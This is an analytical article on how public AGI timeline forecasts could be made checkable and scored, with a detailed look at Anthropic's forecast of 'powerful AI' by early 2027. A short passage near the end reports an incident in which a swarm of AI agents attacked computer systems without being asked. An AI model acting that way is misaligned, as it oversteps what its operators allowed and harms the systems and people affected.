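# Proposed disclosure standards for public AGI timeline claims

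## What the proposed standards ask of a timeline claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The term has no agreed definition beyond that, and many speakers never say which definition they are using. A timeline claim is a public statement about when AGI, or something close to it, will arrive. Heads of AI companies, researchers, campaigners who want development to stop, and sceptics who think AGI is a remote prospect all make timeline claims.

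By 2018, the research project AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, of uneven quality, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions from before 2015 and found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Many people in both groups predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Armstrong and Sotala's work as a reason to stay uncertain about dates.

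Several writers have since suggested what a timeline claim should contain so that people can check it later. Most of them post on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), two sites where people debate AI risk. Together, their suggestions form a three-part disclosure standard. The speaker names an event that a judge could say has or has not happened, gives probabilities for several dates, and enters the claim in a record that nobody can change without others noticing. The parts come from different people with different concerns, and they don't fit together perfectly.

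### What "AGI by 2027" leaves open

Suppose a company head tells an audience to expect "AGI by 2027". A listener would have trouble checking this later, because the speaker has not defined AGI or said whether the deadline is the first day of 2027 or the last. The speaker might be nearly certain, or might think the chance is only one in five. They may also be assuming that no war, ban or chip shortage gets in the way, and they have named nobody to decide whether AGI has been achieved.

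That last gap is easy to underrate. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud from the valley, but on the mountain they can't say at which step they entered it. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI already qualified as AGI. Ord uses a more demanding standard but grants that the question is debatable. So given the same facts, some readers think "AGI by 2027" has already come true, while others think AGI may be decades away.

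Real claims have the same gaps, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects several examples. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which could mean early 2030 if a few is two, or mid-2038 if it is five. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that advanced AI could come as early as 2026 or much later, a claim that no date can refute. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2025 that AGI would "begin to happen" in 2030. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, did rather better in 2011 when he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, which at least gives a scorer a number and a date.

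When a speaker gives only a year, readers also can't tell which statistic it is. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the chance of AGI reaches 50%, and the mode is the single most likely year. AGI forecasts tend to peak in the near future and have a long tail of later dates, which puts the mode well before the median.

The best-known confusion of this kind concerns *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Many people took the title for the group's forecast, but the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and changing it would have been a nuisance, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch. Ord gives a later forecast by Kokotajlo for AI at least as good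 as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo thinks there is only a 27% chance of such AI by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the forecast runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Someone could honestly summarize this forecast as "2028", "2030" or "probably before 2050".

Journalists were confused too. Early in 2026, AI Futures Project had to publish *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* because several newspapers had compared its old modal year with newer figures of a different kind. *The Washington Post*, for example, compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. That median had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but a reader who counts from 2027 sees a delay about a year longer than the actual one. The group acknowledged that it had not given its old medians or its new mode much prominence.

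### Who gains from leaving it open

A vague claim is more likely to be true than an exact one because more outcomes satisfy it. "AI will change everything within a generation" comes true if any one of many more specific predictions does. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that a speaker who avoids taking a stance is more likely to be right, but one who goes into detail gives other people a hypothesis they can examine. A speaker is being strategically vague when they leave out that detail for their own benefit.

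For an AI company, the benefit would come from investors and regulators. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* links the shifting dates to funding cycles, competition and each company's wish to look like the leader. On this account, AGI is always near enough to justify heavy investment and light regulation now, but also distant (one might add, far enough off that no shareholder can demand delivery). In *Frontier Watch*, the founder of a monitoring project says more bluntly that a date is marketing if it has no checkable definition and the speaker would lose nothing by being wrong. The quickest test, according to the founder, is to ask who profits when people believe the date.

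There is not much evidence that companies choose loose wording on purpose. Both works infer the motive from the pattern of statements, and neither has a memo or a witness to confirm it. The founder behind *Frontier Watch* also sells a paid tier of a rival index, and says so openly. A company head who sincerely has no idea when AGI will come would also sound vague. Not all companies are equally vague. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, though the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would still like more precise forecasts from AI companies.

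Campaigners have a different reason, which is that an early date with no probability attached gets attention. A reader commenting on Ord's essay complained that it felt "a bit disingenuous" to build a public scenario around the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. One of the co-authors replied that the most likely year is a fair choice so long as it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The co-author added that they had not explicitly considered how well the idea would spread, although the value of warning people that things could move very soon may have played some part. Even with an answer this candid, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a date was chosen for its effect or for convenience. The benefit may also be short-lived. Ord expects that 2027 will pass and that people will dismiss everyone associated with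 the date, since most of the public takes a named year as the point when they can start complaining.

Sceptics often say that AGI is "not soon", "decades away" or "never with current methods". None of these claims sets a date that will arrive while people are still tracking the forecasts, so a sceptic who makes only such claims can't be shown wrong. Some sceptics are more specific. In a comment on *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a campaigner's post on the EA Forum, one put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. If the commenter had also said what would count as AGI, the forecast would be about as open to being proved wrong as any that anyone has made.

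Some people decline to name dates for reasons that don't obviously benefit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, regards naming particular years as harmful and fears that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions. His critics answer that his choice of which forecasts to attack implies a date anyway. A drawback of a disclosure standard is that it would put the same pressure on him as on an evasive chief executive.

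### An event that someone can judge

The fullest discussion of which event to forecast is an EA Forum post from about 2022, whose writer found fault with all the usual candidates. "AGI" has no standard test, and it emphasizes generality when people mostly care about capability. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that precipitates a change as large as the industrial revolution. The problem is the word "precipitates". If one year's AI would have transformed the economy over ten years, but the next year's AI does it in one, then the later AI precipitates the change even though the earlier AI was already capable of it. "High-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, is clearer, but it probably arrives after the events that people most want warning of.

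That writer thinks a good milestone tracks something people care about and is easy to forecast. Ideally, it is also concrete and depends only on what the AI can do, not on how the rest of the world reacts.

The writer then listed the ambiguities that anyone asking for a forecast should clear up:

- whether the forecast assumes that no catastrophe comes first;
- whether it is the forecaster's own impression, or a considered view that gives weight to what others think;
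- whether the date is when the thing happens or when it becomes feasible;
- whether it assumes that safety worries do not slow the work down.

These details can change the numbers in a forecast. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, then explained that these were close to a personal impression. Allowing for other people's opinions would make the median later and the spread wider. The commenter usually leaves out that adjustment to keep experts from deferring to each other in a circle. A scorer who didn't know this would mistake the personal impression for the commenter's overall forecast.

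A system can meet exact criteria and still miss their point. A forecast of the first published book of fiction by a computer would have come true in 1984, when a program called Racter produced a volume of near-nonsense that found a publisher because a machine had written it. The comments under *AI Risk timelines* discuss the same problem in a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The question defines "weak" AGI as a single unified system that can pass a form of Turing test, score well on a set of language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on an old school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *AI Risk timelines* treats the single-system requirement as a guarantee of generality, because such a system could surely do much else. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a laboratory could train one existing network on precisely those tasks, which would make it unified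 in the required sense but no more general than before.

The author conceded the point, asked what a better test would be, and suggested that the most relevant one was whether AI could do AI research as well as the top staff of AI companies. But this is a terrible test for someone who thinks such AI would soon escape human control, because the judge could give a verdict only after the disaster had begun.

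Ord had a related argument with a reader of *Broad Timelines*. The threshold that matters to Ord is AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, or to double the rate of technological progress. The reader objected that people would dispute for years whether AI had met either condition. Ord agreed that the conditions are vague, but answered that he knew of no precise definition that served the same purpose. A threshold that seems easier to check, such as "AI that can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", leaves the forecaster worrying about the last 1%, some of which people may keep for legal or personal reasons unrelated to the danger.

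Both are right, because someone planning a career or a treaty needs Ord's threshold, while someone scoring forecasts needs the reader's. A speaker could give both the event that matters to them and a checkable stand-in, and say how far apart the two might fall. This would not end the disagreement about dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, concludes that muddled definitions account for some of the dispute, but that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different answers.

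### Probabilities for several dates

In April 2026 a LessWrong user posted a short note, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, after some puzzlement over the phrase. The writer had first taken "two years" to be the mean, the average arrival time weighted by probability. That can't be right for anyone who thinks AGI might never come, whether because of a permanent ban or because some other catastrophe strikes first. Call the chance of "never" *q*. Then

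mean wait = (1 − *q*) × (average wait if AGI arrives) + *q* × ∞

and the sum is infinite, or undefined if one refuses to count "never" as a time at all. It makes no difference how small *q* is. A 1% chance of "never" wrecks the average as thoroughly as a 60% chance.

One fix is to average only over the futures in which AGI arrives (the conditional mean). This gives a finite answer but ignores the chance that AGI never arrives. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of AGI in 2030 and a 60% chance that it never comes has a conditional mean of 2030, the same as someone who is certain of 2030. The note's author guesses that most people mean the median, which Metaculus and several other well-known sources report. But this forecaster has no median either, because the total chance of AGI stays below 50%. A reader of the note said that he usually thinks in modes, and that this makes timelines sound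 shorter. The note's author asks people to say now and then which measure they are using, and to mention "never" if they give it a significant chance.

Probabilities by date avoid most of these problems. A forecaster who writes "10% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2028, 75% by the end of 2030" doesn't have to choose between mean, median and mode, and can account for "never" by letting the figures level off below 100%. The forecaster can also give the same information as the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, known as p10, p50 and p90.

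Commenters on Ord's essay disagreed about how many numbers an audience can handle. One suggested three to five, noting that American universities publish the 25th and 75th percentiles of admitted students' test scores and expect school-leavers and their parents to understand them. Another replied that more than nine in ten people would find three numbers more confusing than two. For a general audience, Ord suggests saying, without percentages, that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. He also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A newspaper could print these probabilities as they stand. Ord's sentence is friendlier, but nobody can score its accuracy because "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 30%.

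*AI Risk timelines* proposes that the headline give the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. If AGI could kill everyone, it argues, the world should have its defences ready by the time the danger becomes serious, and waiting until the chance is 50% would be far too late. In its analogy, people would not wait for even odds if astronomers saw a 10% chance of an alien fleet landing this year. It estimated the 10% date as the end of 2026.

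This is a sensible enough argument about when to prepare, but it has two weaknesses as a rule for public claims. First, the 10% date came from the lower edge of an interval on a website that pools Metaculus and similar markets, so it depends on the disputed criteria of every question in the pool. Most of the replies criticized the milestone, not the arithmetic. The second weakness would remain even with a perfect milestone. If forecasters are well calibrated, nine in ten of their 10% dates will pass before the milestone is reached, and an audience that reads a named year the way Ord describes will conclude each time that the forecasters were wrong. The 10% date belongs in a claim alongside the 50% and 90% dates.

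Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same question differently, with the definition of AGI held fixed, can shift survey answers by ten to fifteen years. A careful speaker who gives probabilities by date would therefore say how they were obtained.

### A record that stays put

Calls for an archive have come mostly from irritated readers. In October 2022, one of them saved a LessWrong post on the imminence of strong AI to the Internet Archive and urged everyone to do the same with similar posts. The reader wanted a permanent public record of who had claimed what, so that people would later know whom to take seriously. Another user wondered whether this would punish the wrong people, since those who predicted wrongly would look worse than those who never predicted anything, and questioned why silence should earn trust. The post's author was willing to have his reputation suffer for a bad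 forecast, but worried that the demand for accountability would turn into telling people to stop talking, and eventually into "arresting seismologists".

The objection has some merit. Outsiders who compile an archive will include whatever annoyed them, so it will contain many bold claims and very few cautious ones. The post's author wanted people who expect AGI late to write down their models and predictions too, and a standard that applied to all public speakers would come closer to that than an archive of other people's embarrassing claims.

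In a 2023 follow-up to the thread, somebody asked whether the forecast had already come true, because it was unclear what the latest models could do. Others pointed out that the author had defined AGI and that no existing model met his definition. The author agreed, so his written definition helped settle the question as much as the saved copy did.

Forecasters also lose track of their own views. Even the AI Futures Project, an unusually open group, found no numerical record for Kokotajlo before 2018 when it tried to chart its members' past medians. It inferred his 2018 median, "something like" 2070, from a 30% chance by 2040. Where a past statement gave only a year, it assumed the middle of that year. A proper forecast log would record the exact wording, the date, the probabilities and every revision. A few scorecards along those lines already exist.

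### The nearest thing to an official rule

No regulator, journal or professional body appears to have adopted all three parts as a rule for public AGI claims. In related work, Sarma and colleagues recommend independent testing of influential forecasting models and systematic comparison of predictions with outcomes, done by institutions independent of the companies they study. Their recommendations are addressed to governments, funders, laboratories and forecasting platforms, and place no duty on a person who publicly predicts a year for AGI.

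The closest official text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the chapter, a company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier beyond what the model has reached. The company then estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of times or a probability distribution, and must come with reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. Whenever the company updates its framework, it adds a version number, a date and a note of what changed and why. It also gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

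One official document can therefore contain a measurable event, a dated estimate and a change log, and companies have agreed to it. The code has 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a regulatory newsletter. The safety chapter's drafters expected its obligations to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The evaluation group METR (2025) has published a template for such frameworks, with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

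It falls well short as a check on public AGI claims, though. The tiers describe particular dangers rather than general intelligence. A company may give a range without a probability, so "between two and eight years" would apparently be enough. Companies also need not make much of this information public. The summary of commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* mentions only summarised versions, published "as necessary". A chief executive who has given EU regulators a careful probability distribution can still say "a few thousand days" on a blog.

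### Scoring three forecasters

If speakers complied, a scorer would usually grade their probabilities with the Brier score. For each date, the scorer subtracts 1 from the stated probability if the milestone had arrived by then, or 0 if it hadn't, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all the dates. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

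Squaring the error means that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the chance she believes. If she believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Three forecasters give the following chances that an agreed milestone will have arrived by the end of the year shown.

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
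|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| C | 1% | 3% | 8% | 30% |

Suppose the milestone arrives in mid-2029, so the right answers were no, no, yes and yes. A's squared gaps are 0.01, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.01, which average about 0.083. B scores about 0.266, mainly because it was 90% sure the milestone would arrive by 2028. C scores about 0.334 because it thought arrival by 2030 very unlikely and arrival by 2035 not much more likely. A has the best score by a wide margin, and C has the worst.

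At the end of 2028, a scorer would have had only two dates to mark. A stood at 0.13, B at 0.53 and C at 0.0005. With the lowest score, C was so far ahead that a newspaper could have declared the matter closed, but six months later it was falling toward last place.

Until the milestone arrives, the correct answer for every date that comes due is "no", so the interim ranking lists forecasters in order of how little chance they gave. Someone who had put 0% on every date would have a perfect score until the day of arrival. This also undermines the incentive to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2026. Reporting 10% gives an expected score of 0.09 and reporting zero gives 0.10, where lower is better, so the honest report does better on average. But if the 10% is right, someone who reported zero will be ahead nine times out of ten when the date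 comes due. A forecaster who cares about next year's ranking and not the final one therefore has a reason to report a lower number.

The interim result carries some information. B gave only a 10% chance that the milestone would still be missing at the end of 2028, while A gave 50% and C gave 97%. Two years without the milestone therefore favor C over B by nearly ten to one, but favor C over A by only about two to one. The Brier scores of A and C differ by a factor of 260, and a reader who treated that ratio as the strength of the evidence would greatly overestimate the case for C over A.

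Even the final order depends on the scorer's choices. If the scorer had left out 2035, B would have finished behind C, at 0.354 against 0.282. If the scorer counts only the probability each forecaster gave to 2029 to 2030, the period in which the milestone arrived, then A gave it 25% while B and C tie for last at 5% each. All four answers depend on a single event, so the four dates are far from being four separate tests. The dates and the scoring rule therefore need to go into the log before anyone knows the outcome, so that the scorer can't choose them to determine who finishes last.

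What can someone who wants to publish interim scores decently do? One answer is to print the scores that are still possible beside the scores so far:

| If the milestone arrives | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2026 | 0.283 | 0.066 | 0.814 |
| in 2027–2028 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.569 |
| in 2029–2030 | 0.083 | 0.266 | 0.334 |
| in 2031–2035 | 0.208 | 0.491 | 0.124 |
| after 2035 or never | 0.408 | 0.736 | 0.024 |

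At the end of 2028 the top two rows drop out. B can no longer win, and whether A or C wins depends entirely on whether the milestone comes before 2031. A headline saying that the sceptic leads by a wide margin would be less accurate.

The other answer is to stop relying on one distant event. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts from which to judge anybody's calibration, and they favour forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. If each speaker also forecast a dozen smaller developments that could happen within a year or two, some would happen and some would not, so always saying "no" would hurt a forecaster's score. Skill at those questions might not carry over to AGI, but a scorer could check whether the events a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, without waiting for AGI.

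## Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, responded to a White House request for advice on an AI Action Plan. In its online announcement of its recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". "Powerful AI" is the company's term for something close to AGI. In the announcement, Anthropic described a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use every digital interface available to a person at a computer. It would also work through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through digital connections.

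Anthropic's forecast was good by the standards of timeline claims. It described the milestone at some length and gave a window of a few months. However, it included no probability and no written test that a judge could apply, and Anthropic worded it differently each time.

### One forecast, several wordings

Anthropic (2025) was more cautious in the full submission, which it emailed to the government on 6 March, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "Could" is weaker than "we expect", and without "early" the window runs to the end of 2027. But in the introduction, Anthropic wrote without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

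The online announcement also credited the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei had published in October 2024. The essay makes a far weaker claim, that powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or much later. In February 2025, after an AI summit in Paris, Anthropic had published another statement, in which Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". This was the closest the company came to giving probabilities by date, since it attached different degrees of confidence to different years, though in words rather than numbers.

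Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, compared most of these statements in the organization's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He took "we expect" to mean a chance above 50% and "could" to mean roughly 25% or more. He read the sentence about the current administration as suggesting perhaps 80% by January 2029, which would still be compatible with only 25% by mid-2027.

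The difference would affect the forecast's score. If powerful AI has not arrived by mid-2027, a forecaster who gave it a 25% chance of arriving by then gets a Brier score of 0.06, and one who said 50% gets 0.25 (lower is better). If it has arrived, the scores are 0.56 and 0.25, so the forecaster who said 50% does better. Anthropic has both wordings on record from the same month, so its admirers and critics can each choose the one they prefer after the fact.

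It is also a little unclear whose forecast this is. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic other than Clark and Amodei with timelines that short, although he thought many employees' timelines were only somewhat longer.

The wording loosened again in 2026. In January Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out. He saw a "decent chance" of the early date and a "very strong chance" of arrival within the next few years. In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws held "for only a year or two longer". (The scaling laws are the observed tendency of AI systems to improve predictably as developers add computing power.)

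One to two years from January 2026 means early 2027 to early 2028, while a year or two from June means mid-2027 to mid-2028. A forecast counted from the day of writing moves later each time someone repeats it, without anyone announcing a delay. Amodei may have actually revised his forecast, or he may just have used a convenient phrase, and a forecast log would show readers which.

### Greenblatt's reconstruction

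Greenblatt wanted a version of the claim that could turn out false. He worked mostly from the longer definition in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which includes properties missing from the March 2025 list, such as millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. An AI like that, he reasoned, ought to be able to take over three kinds of work:

- **AI research.** AI could keep improving AI with almost no human help, at least about as fast as people would manage.
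- **Scientific work that people can do remotely.** In most relevant fields, AI could do nearly all of this work for any one company or laboratory, once it had the background information. It need not do so for all of them at once, because there might not be enough computing power.
- **Remote office work.** AI could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that need no physical presence, with enough capacity to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America.

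He would read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, but he charitably allowed the first six, so the test date is the start of July 2027. Anthropic gave no probability, so he assumed 50%; his own estimate was about 6%. He still gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, and he hoped someone would correct him if he had misunderstood it.

The reconstruction is much easier to judge than the original, but it leaves intermediate outcomes unresolved. Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if, by July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the three kinds of work. He regards automated AI research as the minimum, and as fairly easy to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. But if AI can run AI research by then and still can't replace most accountants, the forecast would be neither clearly false nor clearly true. Outsiders might also learn the answer late,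 since Anthropic never promised to release powerful AI immediately.

Even a clear result would be weaker evidence than people are likely to assume. If powerful AI is absent in July 2027, the result would favor Greenblatt's 6% over the 50% assumed for Anthropic by 94 to 50, or slightly less than two to one. If it is present, the result would favor Anthropic by 50 to 6, or more than eight to one. Greenblatt says a miss at 50% shouldn't change anyone's mind very much, but he thinks it is very important that the people who made the forecast admit the miss.

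Greenblatt based his 6% estimate mainly on METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which AI succeeds half the time. Extending the trend to the end of 2026 gave tasks of about 16 hours, or about three hours at an 80% success rate. Completing tasks of that length is far short of doing an engineer's whole job, and Greenblatt expected AI to do worse on the messier work inside a company than on METR's tests. He also expected a long tail of difficult skills to delay full automation. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

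He was more sympathetic to the objection that the relevant part of the trend was short, because AI could hardly do software work on its own a year and a half earlier, and that another year and a half at that pace might be enough. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. But even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not.

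### The markers for 2026

A forecast this important is worth checking before July 2027. Greenblatt looked for Anthropic predictions that could be checked sooner and found only Amodei's remarks about how much code AI would write. He therefore wrote his own intermediate predictions, working back from a hypothetical arrival of powerful AI in March 2027.

He used *AI 2027* as his template, assuming that Anthropic expects a similar run-up in which AI speeds up AI research. In that scenario, something like powerful AI exists by September 2027. In October 2025, he judged that the real world had reached the scenario's June 2025. He had to fit the remaining 27 months of the scenario into 17 months of real time, so he shortened the intervals to about 60% of their length. In the resulting markers below, engineers' speed means how much faster they would have to think, type and talk without AI to be as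 useful to the company as they are with it.

| Month | Speed of research engineers | What AI usually succeeds at |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (start) | 1.3 times | tasks of about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | not applicable | all or virtually all research engineering |

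Automated AI research follows in February 2027 and powerful AI in March. In the schedule, task length grows roughly tenfold between March and June 2026. Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look about like the March row.

At first sight, Anthropic's figures for 2026 put the company ahead of Greenblatt's schedule. In March it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent guessed that they were getting about four times as much done with Claude, more than double the schedule's marker for that month. (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the poll, and VibeCodeHQ, a small technology site, gives the month.) In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average. The schedule's marker for June was a threefold speed-up.

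But neither number measures what his markers measure. The poll records people's guesses about their own output, and Greenblatt warned that a given speed-up need not raise output by the same factor. The eightfold figure counts code, and engineers with an AI assistant may well produce a lot of code that they would once have done without. In 2025, Anthropic employees had estimated that Claude sped them up by 20 to 40%, so a true fourfold speed-up by March would be an extraordinary jump, though not impossible.

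The only comparable figure for task length is an early one. Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's latest model in January 2026, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to account for the messiness of work inside a company, which gives about two hours. That left two months to reach a full day. Progress was probably behind schedule on task length, though it was ahead of schedule by the staff's guesses.

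*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's September figure for the share of its own AI research and development that Claude leads. This is the most relevant of the figures, since automated AI research is Greenblatt's minimum test. It is hard to compare with his September marker, because an AI could do everything a junior engineer does without leading any work. It can be compared with his February 2027 marker, which would require Claude's share to rise from about a quarter to nearly everything in five months. In June, Anthropic had written "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor without human help.

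It would be rash to rule out powerful AI by early 2027. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside group estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. If the staff's guesses are even half right, engineers had already passed by the spring the speed-up of 1.75 that Greenblatt expected for December.

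Greenblatt said in advance that if June 2026 matched his marker, with engineers about three times as fast and AI usually finishing tasks of several weeks, he would raise his probability from 6% to perhaps 15% and put his median for powerful AI at the start of 2031. Even if Anthropic stayed on schedule through June, he would still have thought its forecast about six times as likely to be wrong as right. Few forecasters publish such plans, and this is probably the most useful part of the post, since readers can check whether he changes his mind by as much as he said he would.

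One limit of this analysis is that Greenblatt chose the markers and Anthropic never agreed to them. He assumed fairly smooth progress. If Anthropic was counting on a sudden jump in early 2027, it could miss every marker without having been wrong about anything it said.

### Ninety percent of the code

Anthropic's only intermediate forecast had a number and a deadline. In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

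Greenblatt concluded that November that, as far as he could tell, the 90% forecast hadn't come true, though the situation was "somewhat complicated". Much of the complication is that Amodei didn't make clear whether he meant code at Anthropic, at AI companies generally, or in the whole world. He also left open whether to count every line that AI produces, including scripts run once and deleted, or only those that end up in a product. Greenblatt thought AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed to the company's shared codebase, and an even larger share of the throwaway scripts.

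Later figures allow a check on a generous reading of Amodei's forecast. The Next Web reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026. Anthropic would presumably have said so if the share had reached 90%, so the forecast appears to have been still unmet eight months after its later deadline, even at a company with every reason to use Claude heavily. But the share had been in the low single digits in February 2025, and anyone who dismissed the forecast that March and expected the share to stay there was much further from the truth than Amodei. A scorer would still have to mark the forecast as a miss, unless Amodei was counting the throwaway scripts.

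Even if he had been right, that would have been little evidence about powerful AI, because the share of code that AI writes is only loosely related to how much useful work gets done. If an engineer writes 100 lines a week and AI adds 900 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, AI is writing 90% of the code, but the engineer is still writing as much as before. If an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI does all of that instantly, the week's work takes 70% as long, so the engineer is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. AI's share of the code has gone from zero to 100%, for a gain of about 40%, which is the top of the range that Anthropic's employees reported in 2025.

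Amodei drew the same distinction in a January 2026 footnote, where he said that writing all of the code and doing a software engineer's job from end to end are "very different things", because engineers also test programs, manage cloud computing and improve products over time, among much else. The point is fair, and it would have been more useful in March 2025. A speaker who offers an intermediate forecast as a sign of progress towards AGI should explain how the two are related.

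### A milestone with many conditions

Amodei's full definition of powerful AI, which he repeated word for word in January 2026, has six properties. The first is that the AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. For example, he says it can "prove unsolved mathematical theorems", write extremely good novels, and write difficult software from scratch.

AI has now clearly met Amodei's mathematical example. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*). A lenient judge could have counted the example as met well before then, because Amodei set no level of difficulty and many unsolved problems are unsolved only because nobody has tried very hard.

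The novels, one example under the first of the six properties, have no agreed judge. The second property requires the AI to have the ordinary tools of a remote worker, such as a keyboard, a mouse and internet access, and to use them with more skill than the most capable humans in the world. This is stricter than the first property, which covers only "most" fields.

The third property is the ability to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, but Greenblatt couldn't tell whether Amodei meant weeks of a person's time or weeks of the AI's. The two readings differ greatly, because an AI that works much faster than people might do a year of human work in a week. The fourth property, control of physical tools through a computer, doesn't specify a level of skill. The fifth requires enough computing power to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which outsiders can hardly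 check.

The sixth requires the copies to be able to work together as human colleagues would. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective" and attacked computer systems without being asked to. The incident is some evidence that AI agents can work together, though perhaps not as human colleagues would.

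Anthropic has never said how many of the six properties must hold. The March 2025 announcement doesn't settle this, since it listed only four, leaving out the speed and the millions of copies. If a forecaster gives each property a 70% chance of holding by July 2027 and treats them as independent, the chance that all six hold is about 12%. The chance that at least five hold is 42%, and the chance that at least four hold is 74%. Requiring at least four instead of all six therefore raises the forecast by 62 percentage points, which is more than the gap between Greenblatt's 6% and the 50% he attributes to Anthropic.

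The six properties are not independent, because a better model tends to be better at most things. If they were all met or all missed together, the chance would be 70% under every rule, and the choice of rule would not matter. Amodei leans toward this view. In another footnote to the January essay, he grants that AI's strengths differ from those of humans, but says it is advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension", so the unevenness may not matter in the end.

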